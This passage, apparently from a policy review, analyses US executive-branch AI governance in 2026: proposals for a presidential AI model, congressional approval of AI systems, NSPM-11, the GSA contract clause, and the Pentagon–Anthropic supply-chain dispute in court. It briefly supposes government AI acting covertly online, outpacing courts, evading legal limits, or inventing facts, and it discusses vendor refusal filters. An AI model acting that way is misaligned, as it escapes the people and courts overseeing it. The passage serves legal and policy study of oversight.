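The lecture's only real example of the fifth mechanism is DOGE's use of Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. This was monitoring, which falls short of steering decisions. Most entries in the 2025 inventory were pilots or not yet in use, which suggests that the practical limits were still largely in place.

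Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer studying at Harvard, agreed that AI could concentrate presidential power but expected it to happen differently. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), he argued that the important change would come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office. The president would consult a central hub connected to separate AI agents, perhaps one for each department, with access to classified and unclassified data. Keeping the agents' data separate would be a safety measure. If the briefing agent invented a fact about an adversary, the other agents might never see it.

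Few existing rules would apply to such a model, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would restrict the data fed into it, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of the prompts and answers. DiNapoli left open whether a president who simply followed the model's advice would be delegating powers that Article II reserves to the president.

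His argument that the model is inevitable is thin because it relies heavily on the habits of company executives. But the distinction affects which remedy would work. Record-keeping rules for the Oval Office would not stop TrumpGPT from screening memos at the Environmental Protection Agency, and job protections for civil servants would not help if a president took bad advice from a chatbot.

### Four risks to the rule of law

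On 1 May 2026 Rozenshtein returned to the subject with O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026). They accept that AI has a role in government, and some of them want a large one. They also grant that human bureaucracy is far from efficient and that a president's ability to carry out a programme has real benefits. But they worry about losing the checks that depend on people doing the work.

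Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. The law protects them if they do, and a later administration may prosecute them if they do not. AI has no such incentives, and according to the article, agencies will probably build it to obey. AI also would not leak, whereas the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up. With AI, the government could act on a large scale before a court could issue an injunction, leaving people to seek remedies afterwards. An AI agent can act online without revealing whom it works for, so the victim of a politically motivated hack might never be able to prove the government was responsible.

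Agencies could reduce some of these risks through design. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders by default. The risk that AI will act faster than courts can respond looks harder to fix. The full Fourth Circuit took until April 2026 to rule on DOGE's access to Social Security data, and that case involved people opening files, which is slower than having AI process them.

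### O'Keefe's approval requirement

O'Keefe had earlier argued for "law-following AI", government systems designed to obey the law. On the Lawfare podcast, Deeks described an experiment that shows one difficulty with this. Lisa Shay, a West Point professor, and colleagues asked 52 programmers to encode a speed limit and find violations in real driving data. One group had to apply the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers, because the programmers had to settle questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counted. Programmers encoding surveillance law would have to settle far more such questions.

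O'Keefe worries that a clever AI system would find gaps in the law. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), first published in Lawfare, therefore proposes that Congress examine individual systems, somewhat as the Senate examines nominees for high office. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Using AI in those areas would be illegal unless Congress had approved the particular system.

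O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines mortgage applications, security camera footage, purchased data and intelligence. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might catch many criminals, but an administration could also use it to search through its opponents' lives while ignoring its allies.

Under the proposal, the Justice Department could build and test this system without permission, using a generous budget from Congress. It would then submit a technical description, the test results, the planned safeguards and a list of who could use the system and for what. A new congressional office would check the submission. The office would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, and security clearances for secret projects. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill approving that system and specifying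 which later changes were allowed. Officials who deliberately deployed an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who knowingly helped them.

O'Keefe calls it reasonable to object that the requirement could stop agencies from using valuable tools, because Congress is gridlocked and has little technical expertise. Still, O'Keefe thinks an AI-run executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. The article also notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. That precedent shows that Congress can legally exercise such control, but not that today's Congress could do it competently.

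O'Keefe's rule would also make an agency wait if gridlock kept Congress from acting, whereas at present the agency can usually go ahead. That is the proposal's main attraction, and also why a president would probably veto it, an obstacle Rozenshtein had raised in the lecture. Approvals would be hard to withdraw, because repealing one would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems, but they seem necessary for all systems.

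The exemption for "narrow" AI is another weak point. O'Keefe considers such AI unlikely to displace large numbers of officials. The tool that flagged the student in Chicago might qualify as narrow. Agencies have already avoided M-25-21's safeguards by arguing over the words "principal basis", and they would probably argue over "narrow" too.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The rules for intelligence agencies changed the following month, without action by Congress. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended the agencies' list of banned uses, the required safeguards for high-impact systems, and the yearly inventories that Patel had hoped to see declassified.

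Trump also ordered OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to replace the old framework within 90 days, by 3 September, with a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy was to include reporting requirements and match M-25-21 as closely as appropriate. A classified annex was due by the same date. It is unclear whether either document appeared on time. Even a policy that closely matched M-25-21 would be looser than the old framework, because M-25-21 does not ban any use outright.

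Much of NSPM-11 is meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. Agencies must make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in models from several vendors, and to begin sharing data and models with one another. They also had to develop standard methods for testing AI.

Agencies still may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The speech rule may be broader than the old one, which covered only unlawful suppression. The surveillance rule adds little because it mostly forbids what was already illegal. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons or immigration decisions, for which the old framework had specific bans.

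NSPM-11 also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. This is sensible for a weapon or an intelligence tool, but it is also the obedience that O'Keefe and colleagues warned about. Systems must operate lawfully, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring that they do, but the text does not require a system to refuse an unlawful order.

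The administration's explanation, in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, was that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made agencies dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet does not identify the provisions responsible. The complaint about vendors may be based on NSM-25's push towards shared general-purpose systems, but NSPM-11 also directs agencies to share technology where possible.

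The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies had lost concrete instructions for protecting rights and been given almost nothing to replace them. That was accurate in June, although EPIC did not mention that a new policy was due. EPIC also criticised the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because privacy protections cover many noncitizens as well. The memorandum separately requires respect for constitutional protections, and it could not take away legal rights. But officials writing the new policy could read the wording as permission to consider only citizens.

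Other readers disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, argued that NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security from that week signaled greater caution. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He approved of holding commanders responsible for AI but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to enforce the principle. The text alone better supports the Small Wars Journal reading, since Trump cancelled the detailed safeguards immediately and left their replacements for later.

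Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote the other half of the Council's article and focused on the agencies' dependence on private companies. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they rely on or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. Breaking Defense reported that such a waiver could cover the National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

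Nguyen thought the ban on disabling systems settled who controls an AI system after the government buys it, but it left open who decides which uses are lawful. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the next defence and intelligence bills.

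## AI policy made through government contracts, 2026

Months before NSPM-11, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who decides what the military may do with AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for that work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI selects and attacks targets by itself. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. This language lets the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose, even if the vendor's own policy prohibits it.

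Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

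Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

### Tillipman on regulation by contract

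In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, published in Lawfare on 10 March, Tillipman (2026) argued that using private deals to set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons was a larger problem than whether the Pentagon or Silicon Valley should control military AI, the subject of most of the debate. Congress debates a statute in public, and a later administration cannot drop it by renegotiating. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so even if Anthropic had kept its two restrictions, they would not have applied to OpenAI or xAI.

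A company's remedies depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the government can order changes or end the agreement whenever it likes. The Contract Disputes Act lets the company object, but the company usually has to keep working in the meantime, and any award is usually money. A vendor that caught the Pentagon breaking a ban on surveillance might therefore get compensation years later without stopping the surveillance.

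Many of the military's AI deals appear to be Other Transactions, agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Anthropic's July 2025 award, worth up to $200 million over two years, was one. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, so only the rules the parties negotiated govern disputes. Claude also reached classified networks inside a system sold by Palantir, a defence software company. In such arrangements, a commercial agreement between two companies may set some of the limits on military use.

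A vendor can threaten to withdraw, but by then the disputed use has happened. The vendor may also be unable to carry out the threat. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

### OpenAI's terms as an example

OpenAI's agreement allowed "any lawful use" and based its limits on existing laws and Pentagon policies. After users and AI company employees protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March. The main amendment begins "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

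If an analyst asked the system to trace a foreign suspect's contacts through commercial location data, and the answer included profiles of forty Americans, the Pentagon could say it was looking for the foreigner and did not intentionally monitor anyone else. Tillipman warned that the word "intentionally" might make the whole prohibition ineffective. To prevent that, the contract would have to define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like these profiles, or require special handling for them.

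The opening phrase could either confirm that such surveillance is illegal as well as banned, or limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leaned towards the second reading, because the other published terms leave the Pentagon to interpret the law. If Pentagon lawyers decided that using the location data required no warrant, OpenAI could object only afterwards. OpenAI says the contract refers to the law as it exists today. That might protect it against later changes, but the Pentagon would still be the first to decide what today's law means.

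OpenAI also has technical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, controls access, and can use automated filters to check for banned uses. Tillipman thought these might be the best protection in the deal, since they can stop a use before it happens. But Hegseth had told the department to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. The published terms do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

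Tillipman's argument is persuasive, but she gave Anthropic's approach too much credit when she described the vendor as keeping the power to enforce its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that those limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic's wording was clearer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had less ability to enforce it, which strengthens Tillipman's case against relying on contracts.

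Contracts still have some value while the law lags behind the technology, which is why Amodei wanted the surveillance ban. O'Keefe's proposal that Congress approve individual systems would replace such bans with public law, but a vendor negotiating in 2026 could not rely on it.

### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

In March GSA proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. Its draft clause would have required vendors to allow any lawful government use and would have overridden vendors' own terms where the two conflicted. In her second article, *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) agreed that agencies needed better control of their data, more testing and a way to leave a supplier, which were also aims of M-25-22. She objected that GSA had packed too many goals into one clause and had begun to dictate how vendors build their products.

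GSA revised the draft in June and issued another version in late September through a "class deviation", which puts a clause into use before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

**Data.** The March draft barred vendors from using government data to improve their models for other customers. It counted logs and metadata as government data but exempted technical data that revealed no "usage context", a term it left undefined. Tillipman explained why the boundary matters by separating three kinds of information:

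- Telemetry covers things like response times and crashes, which a vendor needs to keep the service running.
- "Data dust" is her name for the traces of how officials use a system, such as which answers they reject. A vendor could use these to guess what an agency will want to buy next.
- Feedback can be harmless, as when a user reports an invented citation, but a long series of corrections can reveal an agency's priorities. The draft claimed government ownership of all of it.

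The September clause defines usage context as information that exists because the government used the AI and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. Will notes that this resembles a test Tillipman proposed at a GSA listening session in July. GSA therefore addressed her objection that the definition was missing, though officials and vendors will still disagree about which inferences are "material".

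**Small sellers.** Under the March draft, the company holding the contract was responsible for every firm behind its product. Tillipman gave the example of a small company selling a document tool built on Claude. The company would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance with little ability to check it, and a false assurance could lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The June draft required "due diligence" over a product's developers, operators and other providers. The September clause requires "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors and passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA addressed much of this objection by covering fewer companies, but the seller remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

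**Foreign AI.** M-25-22 told agencies to maximise their use of American AI, but the March draft required contractors to use only American AI. Tillipman asked how this would apply to products with foreign or open-source components. The September clause partly answers her question. Contractors need not pass down the foreign-control requirements for models whose architecture, weights, code and data are all published, but they must do so for models with only published weights.

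**Ideology.** The March draft also required "unbiased AI", a requirement taken from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and OMB memorandum M-26-04. AI systems had to be neutral and nonpartisan and could not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Tillipman supported demands for accuracy but objected that the government would judge neutrality with tests it did not have to disclose.

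After complaints about the June draft, GSA removed most of this language. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design language models that are accurate and objective and that admit uncertainty. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had fixed performance problems.

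The March draft prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require vendors to retrain their models. Tillipman pointed out that vendors often block medical or legal questions because the model may give a confident wrong answer. A vendor that removed those blocks might violate the clause's separate requirement for truthful output, and the draft did not specify who would pay for the resulting mistakes.

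It is unclear whether the September clause kept the refusal ban or the any-lawful-use term, the two terms that would do the most to extend Hegseth's policy to civilian agencies. Will describes the clause in detail but mentions neither. Vendors must now report changes that materially weaken a model's guardrails within seven days, which suggests that GSA sees some value in guardrails, but GSA could require these reports and still ban refusals.

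### The designation in court

Lawfare published its first full analysis of Hegseth's designation of Anthropic three days after he announced it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, expected the Pentagon to rely on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law that covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. They argued that an open contract restriction was not sabotage, and that Hegseth could hardly call Claude an urgent danger while keeping it for six months. They conceded that a vendor able to restrict uses during a military operation could be a weak point, whatever its motives.

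Lawfare's main early analysis came partly from Rozenshtein, who later filed friend-of-the-court briefs supporting Anthropic on 13 March and 22 April, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March rested on both § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

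On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and the Pentagon's four-page justification cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

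Lin's court agreed with Endrias and Rozenshtein that § 3252 is aimed at covert attacks. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. A day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic. Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

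On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). FASCSA is worded more broadly than § 3252, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the statute did not require a bad motive. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

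On that reading, Katsas needed only to find that Anthropic's restrictions could stop Claude from working as the Pentagon intended. He noted that the restrictions had blocked government tasks more than once, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure of the model. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government, had argued much the same. It wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold technology is a risk even without intent to sabotage.

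Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The two rulings can both stand because the statutes are worded differently. FASCSA's phrase "any person" weakens the argument that it covers only foreign enemies. Henderson's reading also has support, since "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage. Endrias and Rozenshtein had expected FASCSA to give Anthropic 30 days' notice, but the law lets an agency head delay notice for urgent national security reasons. This helps explain why their prediction held in California and failed in Washington.

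The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI, and that prompt notice with a later chance to respond was enough. The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin noted that a known case of blocked prompts, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved Claude's commercial version, not the version made for national security users. She added that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

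Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Deeks had treated that opacity as a reason to supervise agencies more closely, but at the hearing it was used as a reason to defer to one. Opacity is also a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

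### After the two rulings

The decisions let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott and most of the agency bans that followed Trump's order. Neither court decided whether using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare would be lawful, so under an "any lawful use" contract the government still makes that judgement first. The FASCSA ruling also makes it riskier for other vendors to refuse such a contract.

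On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Two days later, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law pointed to other threats.

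On 20 November, in Lawfare's most recent analysis, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast. As of late November, the request for the full court to hear the case was still pending and the exclusion remained in force.
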